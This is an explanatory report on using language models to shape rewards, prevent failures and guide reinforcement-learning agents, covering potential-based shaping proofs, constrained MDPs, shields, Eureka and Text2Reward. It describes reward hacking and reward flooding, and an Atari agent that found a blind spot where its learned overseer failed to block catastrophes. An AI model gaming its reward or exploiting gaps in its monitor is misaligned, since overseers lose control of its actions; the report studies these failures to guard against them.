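# Language models in reinforcement learning: reward shaping, failure prevention and action guidance

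## How an agent learns from reward and where a language model can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Programs that play Atari games and many robot controllers learn this way.

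Reinforcement learning has two long-standing weaknesses. Rewards are often so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from, and a reward for finishing a task usually carries no information about what the agent must avoid along the way. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to address both problems with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which acquire a good deal of general knowledge by learning statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. For example, a language model can supply the knowledge that keys open doors and lava kills before the agent has any experience in a maze.

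*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates work that uses reinforcement learning to improve a language model from work that uses a language model to help train another agent. In the first kind, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the language model is the learner, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). This report covers the second kind, where the learner is a separate control agent, typically a much smaller neural network that crosses a grid, steers a simulated car or moves a robot arm.

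### A grid with a key, a door and lava

One small example can carry most of the vocabulary. MiniGrid is a collection of grid worlds for testing learning agents. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door in a dividing wall and walk to a green square on the far side. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions, of which five do anything: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. Now add some squares of lava from a sister environment, where, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page, touching lava ends the attempt with zero reward. (The combined grid is only an illustration. MiniGrid offers the two hazards separately.)

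The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is locked. MiniGrid agents see only part of the state, a patch of seven by seven cells. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal, touches lava or runs out of steps. Together, the states, actions, rewards and rules of movement form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

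The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form, which expands to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. In MiniGrid, the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and that reward equals 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ step limit). With a limit of 600 steps, an agent that finishes in 60 earns 0.91 and one that takes 540 earns 0.19. If γ is 0.99, the reward of 0.91 adds about 0.50 to the return from the starting square, because it is 60 actions away.

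### Why a sparse reward teaches so little

A *sparse reward* is one that the agent receives only rarely, for example when it completes the whole task. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. To earn any reward in the grid, it has to face the key and choose "pick up", reach the door and choose "toggle", then go through and find the green square, all by chance, before the step limit and without stepping into lava. Until that happens, every episode has a return of zero.

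The arithmetic of learning shows why this is so damaging. Many algorithms, among them *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used method that improves the policy in small steps, follow a gradient:

∇J = E[ Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect after taking that action. The formula makes an action more likely in proportion to its expected return. If no episode has reached the goal, the data give an estimate of zero for Q everywhere, so the sum is zero and the policy has no direction in which to improve. Any remaining changes to the policy come from noise in the network's early estimates and from any bonus the algorithm gives for acting randomly.

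*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO agents on DoorKey for 3,000 episodes with only the goal reward. The success rate was nearly 100% on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid.

Lava makes exploration harder because each fall cuts it short. The agent gets zero reward for falling in, the same as for running out of time, so an agent that has never reached the goal loses no reward by walking into lava. Only after it has succeeded a few times does it have a reward to lose by falling in. The Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page offers a version of a lava maze with ordinary walls in place of the lava and describes it as much easier.

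### Failure states

A *failure state* is a state that ends the attempt, does damage, or puts the goal out of reach. Lava is the simple case because it ends the episode, which gives the agent a clear record of where it went wrong.

Harm that does not affect the reward is harder to deal with, because there is no such record. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, includes a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The reward covers only getting to the goal, while a separate performance score subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can move it again. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight into the corner earns a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while a detour that avoids the penalty earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward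 will therefore push the box into the corner, and better training will make it do so more reliably.

An agent can also reach a *dead end*, a state from which it can keep acting but will come to a bad ending whatever it does (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019, *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, if the agent could drop its key into the lava, it would be unharmed and the episode would continue, but no sequence of actions could then open the door. In their slides, Fatemi and colleagues assume that the environment signals a bad ending when the agent enters it, but they don't assume this for dead ends, which may come much earlier. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to intensive care, looking for conditions of septic patients from which no treatment would prevent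 death. It pointed out that the states just before a dead end may be the most important to flag, because they are the last ones where a different choice still helps.

How heavily to weigh a failure is a separate decision. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) distinguishes problems in which a dead end carries a finite penalty from those in which the agent must avoid it whatever else it gives up. Many later papers on safe learning use a compromise, the *constrained MDP*. It counts unsafe events in a separate signal, the *cost*, and the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost within a fixed limit. A larger reward at the goal therefore does not raise the limit on trips through the lava.

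### Three jobs for a language model

Language models are most often used for *reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. For example, a designer or a language model might add a reward of 0.2 when the agent picks up the key. The model usually shapes rewards by writing a short program that adjusts the reward at each step of the episode. Alternatively, the model can score the agent's behaviour directly. A *vision-language model*, which relates images to text, can do this by rating how well a picture of the scene matches a sentence such as "the door is open".

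Small mistakes in the reward program can have large effects. If the program gives a bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent holds the key, standing still with the key for 600 steps yields 6, while reaching the goal yields less than 1. This is *reward flooding*, where small repeated bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing. It is one form of *reward hacking*, which means collecting high reward without doing the intended task. *Potential-based shaping*, which adds only the discounted change in a score assigned to states, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewards written by a language model rarely take this form unless the designer requires it.

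A language model can also help keep the agent out of failure states. It can identify which events should count as costs, or it can act as part of a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. In the grid, a shield would remove "move forward" from the available actions whenever the next square is lava. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) combines this kind of restriction with reward shaping and tests the combination on tasks that include DoorKey on a 16×16 grid.

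Finally, the model can propose goals ("fetch the key first") or single actions ("toggle now"). The agent may have to follow the advice, or it may only receive extra reward for doing so. In most designs, it still learns its own policy.

Surveys divide the field along similar lines. Pternea and colleagues list reward shaping, goal generation and the policy itself. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) lists reward, planner and agent. Neither has a category for preventing failure, but I don't take this to mean that nobody works on it.

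The timing of queries to the language model also matters a lot. In *one-shot generation*, researchers use the first reward function the model writes. This takes a single query, but training cannot correct an error in the function. Researchers can also query the model between rounds of training. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train an agent for 500 episodes on a draft reward, send the success rate and a diagnosis of likely faults back to the model, and ask for a revision, up to three times. The whole design takes one to four queries. Querying at every step could take 1.8 million queries over 3,000 episodes of up to 600 steps, so step-by-step advice requires a fast model or a way to query less often.

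A policy that learned from a shaped reward can run without the language model once deployed, but a shield protects the agent only while it is running.

### Forerunners

The idea of turning language into reward is older than large language models. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave an agent extra reward for completing written commands in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used the same game in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 6,870 descriptions of short clips of play from online workers, trained a network to predict whether an agent's recent actions matched an instruction, and used its output as a potential-based shaping reward. On each of 15 tasks, they ran PPO ten times with each of three instructions and ten times with the game's goal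 reward alone. After 500,000 steps, the agents with language had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 without. The paper reports a 60% gain, but the increase between these figures is 69%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one. A limitation is that the method needed thousands of human descriptions from one game.

The forerunner of failure prevention by language models was a human who could veto an agent's actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an Atari agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier called the "Blocker" then learned to imitate those decisions and took over. The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden events were simple. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. A comparison agent that received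 a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this appears to be because the network kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger and had to relearn it by repeating the forbidden action.

Two problems from that experiment still matter for language models. The first is that a learning agent will find the errors of whatever oversees it. An early Blocker failed after 16 million frames because the agent found a corner of the screen where dying earned points and the Blocker did not detect that a death was coming. The second is the labour of supervision. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising an already careful agent in Pong would take 110 days, because dangerous moments would be so rare. A language model that can already recognise danger is an obvious candidate for that work, if its judgement is good enough.

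They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. A model that guards against dead ends has to look much further ahead, because by the last moment it is too late to avoid them.

### How to read the experiments

Two training runs with identical settings can end very differently, because the network starts from random values and the agent explores at random. The *seed* is the random starting point of a run, and researchers use several seeds to measure how much results vary by chance. On the Lava Gap grid, Wang and colleagues found that plain PPO succeeded in 64.4% of episodes on average over ten seeds, with a spread of 23.7 points either way, so a single run there would be close to worthless as evidence.

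When a language model writes the reward, chance enters twice, since the model might have written a different program. If J is the final performance and f the reward function, Wang and colleagues split the variance as

Var[J] = Var_f(E[R|f]) + E_f(Var[R|f])

where R is the return of a single run. The term Var_f(E[R|f]) is the luck of which program the model wrote, and E_f(Var[R|f]) is the luck of training on it. Ten seeds with one reward function measure only the luck of training.

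A *baseline* is the method a new one has to beat. Plain PPO on a sparse reward is a weak baseline, as the 2.3% on DoorKey suggests. A reward written by a human expert and a general-purpose bonus for visiting unfamiliar states are both much stronger baselines. The methods should also get the same amount of practice. The three trial rounds in the revision scheme bring its total to as many as 4,500 episodes, 50% more than the 3,000 its competitors get. An *ablation* removes one component and repeats the experiment to test whether that component caused the improvement. Without an ablation, a gain attributed to the language model may come from a longer prompt or extra attempts.

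Success rate and number of failures are different measures, and neither can be calculated from the other alone. An agent that never moves never falls into lava, but its success rate is zero. If an agent reaches the goal in 64% of episodes, the other 36% may have ended in lava or when time ran out, and the difference matters to anyone who plans to build the robot. The measurement period also matters. Wang and colleagues compute success over the last 100 training episodes, which is a sensible way to judge what an agent has learned but leaves out every fall in the previous 2,900 episodes. Saunders and colleagues plot reward and total catastrophes separately. Early falls waste only computing time in a simulator, but each one may require a repair on a physical machine.

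## What can be proved about shaping, penalties and blocking

Some facts about shaping, penalties and shields can be proved from the definitions of reward and return. Each holds only under conditions that a language model's output often fails to meet.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the *potential*, which rises as the agent gets closer to finishing. In the key-and-door grid, Φ might be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent holds the key and 0.5 once the door is open. Potential-based shaping adds this reward to every step:

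F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999) proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. They also proved a partial converse, that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other bonus for single steps is certain to leave the best policies unchanged. The chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the first result to work by Porteus in 1975.

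The proof is short. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero because γ^N does, as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

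This is why the agent earns nothing extra by repeating a cycle of states. Suppose the grid let the agent drop the key and pick it up again. With γ = 0.99, picking it up gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.2, which is discounted to −0.198, so the two rewards cancel. A plain bonus of 0.2 for each pick-up would reward the agent every time it repeated the cycle.

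The shaping reward for a single step can be misleading. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent stands still ten squares away. Every step then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, which looks like a reward for standing still, and over an endless episode these rewards add up to 10 after discounting. But an agent that walks straight to the goal also gets a discounted total of exactly 10, plus the goal reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the general point that single steps round a loop may give positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

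In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training, which matters if a language model revises its scores between rounds. For the theorem to hold, each step must subtract the score in force when the agent left one state and add the score in force when it arrived in the next. Algorithms that store and reuse old steps can break this rule. Bahrpeyma notes that the terms no longer cancel if these algorithms update the arrival score but keep the old departure score.

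Other forms of shaping can preserve the best policy under other assumptions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that uses the agent's estimates of each action's value to correct a bonus, so that an action that is worse for the task stays worse after the bonus is added. According to Bahrpeyma, the method's guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies.

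### Why the final state must score zero

The agent's actions help determine which final state an episode reaches, so a non-zero potential in that state acts like an extra reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, entering the first gives a total of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent should choose the second, but the first gives a higher total whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 990 and 109.9.

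This mistake is easy to make with failure states. A potential based on distance to the goal is high for lava beside the goal, so an agent that dies there keeps the shaping reward for its progress. Setting the lava's potential to zero removes that reward on the last step. Grześ shows that setting the last step's shaping reward to zero instead isn't enough, because the same distortion can then arise one step earlier.

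The rule also applies to time limits. When an attempt runs out of time, its last state counts as final and must have a potential of zero in that attempt. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it.

### A bonus for every step

Without this cancellation, a small bonus can make finishing the task a mistake. Suppose a program pays 0.02 for every step, γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal pays 1. An agent that walks in circles for ever collects

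0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step collects ten bonuses, worth 0.19 after discounting, and a goal reward worth 0.99⁹, or 0.91. Its total is about 1.10, which is less than it would get by walking in circles. Any bonus above about 0.0101 per step would have the same effect.

A time limit does not fix this, because the agent then does best by circling until the last moment. With a limit of 60 steps, finishing on the final step is worth about 1.46, still more than finishing on the tenth. This is reward flooding, which audits have since found in rewards written by language models.

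In the best-known early case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the reward. Bahrpeyma credits this failure with motivating the 1999 theorem. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simpler case, a grid where each step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, with no discounting. An agent can earn an unlimited return by stepping back and forth forever, while reaching the goal ends the rewards. Knox proposes a reward of −1 per step until the goal, which makes the return equal to minus the time taken.

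If every step carries a penalty, an agent that has not yet found the goal can do better by stepping into lava early than by wandering forever. At −0.02 per step, wandering forever gives a return of −2.0, while stepping into lava on the third step gives about −0.06. According to Knox, adding the same amount to every reward is harmless if all possible attempts from a given state have the same length. This condition fails when goals and failures end the episode.

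The theorem covers reward code from a language model only if the code takes the potential-based form and adds to the task's reward. Bahrpeyma puts generated programs that replace the task's reward in a separate category, where the guarantee does not apply without a separate proof. A designer can enforce the potential-based form by asking the model only for the potential function Φ and leaving the subtraction to fixed code, as researchers have tried in games.

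Human designers have often ignored the theorem too. Knox reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in 13. He examined eight of those 13 in full detail, and none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

### Penalties change the objective on purpose

A designer adds a penalty for failure because the original reward ranks some policies wrongly, so a proof that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged would show that the penalty had not fixed the problem.

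Without a penalty, falling into lava is no worse than standing still, so any chance of success makes crossing worthwhile. Now suppose that crossing succeeds 90% of the time for a reward of 1 and otherwise incurs a penalty C. Ignoring discounting, crossing is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × C

Standing still is worth 0, so it is better than crossing once C exceeds 9. More generally, if crossing succeeds with probability p, the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p = 0.5 and 99 when p = 0.99. Choosing C therefore means choosing how much risk the agent should take.

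The right penalty for a skilled agent can be far too high for an untrained one. If an untrained agent gets across only 30% of the time, its break-even penalty is about 0.43. With C = 5, crossing is worthwhile for the skilled agent, but the untrained agent does best by standing still. It then gets no practice at crossing and may never become skilled.

Penalties can also be too low. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. A drive that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the agent should set off, even though the people responsible for the car may well prefer to leave it parked. Knox also checked nine published reward functions for driving, and seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never moved. This can happen when a car earns 1 for each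 stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash, because a car that completes four stretches and then crashes still earns 3.

Some learning algorithms clip every reward to a range such as −1 to 1, which can shrink even a huge penalty. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000,000 and the reward for arriving is 1, clipping reduces the penalty to 1. The success rate above which driving is worthwhile then falls from 99.9999% to 50%.

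### Costs with a budget

A constrained MDP avoids the need to guess the right penalty. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. If each fall into lava has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.05 allows one fall in 20 attempts on average.

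A common way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a number known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. The algorithm adjusts λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while cost exceeds its budget and falls when there is room to spare.

The crossing that fails 10% of the time exceeds a budget of 0.05 if the agent always crosses. With α = 10, the penalty then rises by 10 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.5 per update and reaches the break-even value of 9 after 18 updates. Above 9, the agent stands still, so it never falls and the penalty decreases. The best policy within the budget crosses on half of all attempts, which gives an average reward of 0.45 and a fall on 5% of attempts. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to choose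 at random in this way.

Solving for the penalty size gives the right answer to the original problem only under certain mathematical conditions, and an agent with a neural network typically only approximates that answer. The budget also limits only the average. In the example, the agent exceeds it throughout the first 18 updates, and even the final policy occasionally falls in. Such violations might be acceptable for wear on a motor but not for hitting a pedestrian. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter constraints that must hold at every step and note that designers often enforce these with a separate safety filter.

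### What a formal shield guarantees

A formal shield calculates the danger of an action before the agent takes it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_min(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. P_min(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from there, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows any action whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. A *pre-shield* offers the agent only the safe actions, while a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

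Because the calculation also covers later steps, the shield can intervene early. Suppose a grid has a slippery floor, so that 4% of moves go in one of the three other directions at random. An agent next to a lava square then has at least a 1.3% chance of falling in, whichever way it tries to move. If the threshold is 1%, no action from that square is safe, and Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least dangerous one. But the shield would normally have blocked the deliberate move onto that square. It also blocks actions that are likely to lead to a dead end, which has a P_min of 1 if a bad ending counts as unsafe.

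A threshold for single actions does not by itself limit the risk of a whole attempt. A hundred moves, each with an independent 1% risk of disaster, would together carry a 63% risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk allowance for the whole attempt. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new allowance to each state it might reach. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the current allowance, and no state can receive less than its P_min.

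They prove that under these rules the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no higher than the initial allowance. The proof covers every policy the agent can learn under the shield, so the bound holds from the first step of training. They also prove that if the shield uses exact values of P_min, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that respect the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO and no language model. One test used a 20×20 grid with lava, a 4% chance of slipping and a 1% limit on the probability of falling into the lava. The shielded agent stayed within the limit during training and testing and earned a reward of almost 1. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO, another constrained method, both appeared to learn the limit but earned much less reward. Plain PPO learned much faster than the shielded agent because it headed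 straight for the goal and ignored the lava.

The guarantee requires knowing the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), at least for everything that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. Pranger and Könighofer's software needs a model of the environment in a formal language, a definition of what is unsafe, with a threshold, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

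The model can leave out irrelevant details. For the lava grid, it needs the positions of the agent and the lava but not the key. The software can generate such models automatically for an extended version of MiniGrid, but a person would have to write one for a robot in a kitchen. If the agent slips 8% of the time on the real floor but 4% of the time in the model, the guarantee holds only in the model.

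### Why a language model's judgement carries no such guarantee

A shield's guarantee comes from calculating the risk of every action in every state using known probabilities. A language model can judge a move without a formal model of the environment, but it does no such calculation, so its reliability in a given environment has to be measured.

Even a small error rate makes a miss likely over many dangerous moves. If a judge catches 95% of dangerous moves and its errors are independent, its probability of catching all of 100 such moves is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and on average it misses five. To have a 99% probability of catching all 100, it would need to catch about 99.99% of dangerous moves.

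Showing with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 99.99% of dangerous moves requires testing it on about 30,000 of them without a miss. This follows from a standard statistical rule that if a judge misses none of n dangerous moves, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and an agent that is still learning keeps getting into new ones.

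Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a language model may miss one kind of hazard every time. The agent is then safer than the calculation suggests if it never meets that hazard, but if it can earn reward there, it will keep going back, as the Atari agent did when it found the corner of the screen where the Blocker failed.

False alarms are also a problem. If one move in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge blocks 5% of safe moves, it blocks about 50 safe moves for every dangerous one it catches. If it consistently blocks a move the task requires, the agent cannot finish the task.

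A language model could instead write the environment model that a formal shield uses. People could then inspect and test the environment model before training begins, and the shield's risk calculation would be exact for the environment as described. Any error in the description would still undermine the guarantee.

### Whether the advice is any good

None of these theorems implies that a language model's advice is informative. A cost budget limits only the events someone chose to count, and a shield keeps the agent out of only the states someone labelled unsafe. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorems on shaping show that it is safe, not that it helps. A random potential satisfies them as well as a carefully chosen one. Some methods let the influence of advice fade to zero during training and provably recover the original best policy in the end, but this guarantee holds even when the advice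 is useless.

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With this potential, the best action in any state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. But knowing these returns would mean having already solved the task, and a language model can only guess at them. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple agents that store their estimates in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potential, Φ, as the agent's first estimate of how good each state is. A good guess therefore leaves the agent with less to learn, but the agent has to correct a bad one.

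Some proofs show that shaping helps, but they apply only to particular kinds of shaping. Bahrpeyma cites a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that specific shaping choices reduce how much experience an agent needs.

With neural networks, even changes that should make no difference in theory can affect learning. For example, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally more than ordinary shaping. The potential-based rewards were easier to tune, however, because the results depended much less on their size.

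## Simulations in which the model writes the reward code

Researchers ask a language model for reward functions, train policies on them and keep the functions that work, because no theorem can settle whether the model's rewards will help an agent learn. Almost all of this work uses physics simulators, where thousands of copies of a robot can practise in parallel. The theorem on potential-based shaping rarely covers the generated programs, so researchers need a separate measure of success to identify bad rewards.

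### How Eureka searches for a reward function

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this work with a search built around GPT-4. One of its tasks is to open a cabinet with a robot arm.

The prompt contains a short description of the task ("To open the cabinet door") and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. A script extracts that code and leaves out any existing reward. The prompt also includes general instructions for GPT-4 to write a program that returns the total reward and each of its components, such as one for reaching the handle and one for moving the door.

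GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently, so at least one is likely to run even if others crash. If half of all drafts crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.5^16, or about 0.0015%. In every environment, the first batch contained at least one function that ran.

Next, the system trains one policy with PPO on each working function and ranks the policies by the benchmark's *task score*. For the cabinet, the score is 1 if the door has moved by more than 0.39 units and 0 otherwise. In each round, the system selects the function whose policy scores highest.

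GPT-4 receives the winning code and a written summary of its training, which lists the value of every reward component and the task score at regular intervals. The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the summary. GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove any component that hardly changes, and start again if the success rate stays near zero. It then writes 16 new versions of the winning code. This is an *evolutionary search* in which the language model writes the variants and they are selected by task score.

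A search lasts five rounds and returns the best function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, for a total of up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs. They then measured the performance of the final reward with five more PPO runs.

They also published a series of GPT-4's edits for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first draft added together a term for correct rotation and the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, which paid the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced the distance with a term that grows as the fingers get closer. Another edit introduced a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, equal to

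0.2 × e^(−5(v − 0.5))

where v is the speed of rotation. The penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. A search can easily keep a mistake like this, because it judges the trained policy and never checks whether the code makes sense.

### Eureka's results

The test covered 29 tasks in the Isaac Gym simulator. Nine came with the simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The other 20 required robot hands to do things like pass an object or open a bottle. The baseline was the human-written reward functions supplied with the tasks.

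Ma and colleagues state that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks. That figure appears to include ties. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or outperformed the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on a normalised score:

(score − sparse score) ÷ |human score − sparse score|

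The sparse score is what an agent achieves when it trains on the task score alone. A result of 1 means Eureka matched the human reward, and 0 means it did no better than the sparse one. The ratio can become very large when the human reward barely improves on the sparse one. If the sparse reward scores 10, the human reward 11 and Eureka 15, the result is 5. To limit this, Ma and colleagues clipped each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The lower limit also hides how far Eureka fell below the sparse reward on any task where it did worse.

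The repeated rounds seem to matter, since writing 32 functions at once did worse than two rounds of 16. When the feedback contained only the task score, without the separate reward components, the average result on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but the rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks. Language to Rewards, an earlier method that fills in templates, performed about as well as Eureka only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, though it had only 16 functions per search, while Eureka had 80.

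The best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn a pen to random orientations. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row, while a policy trained from scratch on spinning couldn't complete a single cycle.

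Selection by task score can also compensate for bad instructions. In the official description of the DoorOpenInward task, the goal is to close an open door, but the score counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart. GPT-4 was therefore given a misleading description, but selection still favoured policies that opened the door.

Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so five searches for each of 29 tasks could take up to 145 days on that machine. According to Ma and colleagues, four older V100 processors are enough for a search, so a university laboratory could run a single task. The method depends on fast simulation because hundreds of training runs on a physical arm would be impractical. The later DrEureka still trained in simulation before moving to a real robot.

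### Human comments in place of a search

A month earlier, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had proposed *Text2Reward*, a method that needs less computation. An expert describes the environment in compact, Python-style code that lists the objects, their properties and the functions a reward may use. GPT-4 receives this description with an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and writes one reward function. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. These retries reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

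After training, a person can watch a video of the policy and comment on it in ordinary language, and GPT-4 then revises the reward. The person does not need to know how to program, but has to decide whether the reward is good enough, because the method does not automatically select rewards by task score.

Xie and colleagues tested the method, without human comments, on 17 simulated manipulation tasks from two benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, with five seeds per reward function. On 13 tasks, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-tuned rewards in both success rate and learning speed, even though the learning algorithm's settings suited the expert rewards.

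One of GPT-4's wins over the expert reward came partly from an easier objective. The expert reward for opening a door includes a last stage in which the robot steadies the door. GPT-4's version left this stage out, and the policy learned faster and finished the task in a slightly different way. Whether this is a better design depends on whether the task requires the door to be steady.

Human comments helped most on a task where the robot stacks one cube on another. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4's prompt included an expert reward for a different task as an example. The improvement was smaller without the example. This evidence is weak because each condition had only three reward functions and the researchers wrote the comments themselves.

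Xie and colleagues also transferred policies for picking up and stacking cubes from the simulator to a real Franka Panda robot arm. The transfer required minor calibration and some random noise to help the policies cope with differences between the simulator and reality. A depth camera and an image-segmentation model were used to estimate the cubes' positions. The results are presented in still frames and videos, which show that the transfer can work but not how often it does.

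### Rejecting a reward before training on it

Training takes up most of Eureka's computation, and much of it uses rewards that a simple check could have ruled out. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system with such a check. Like Text2Reward, CARD gives the language model a Python-style description of the environment.

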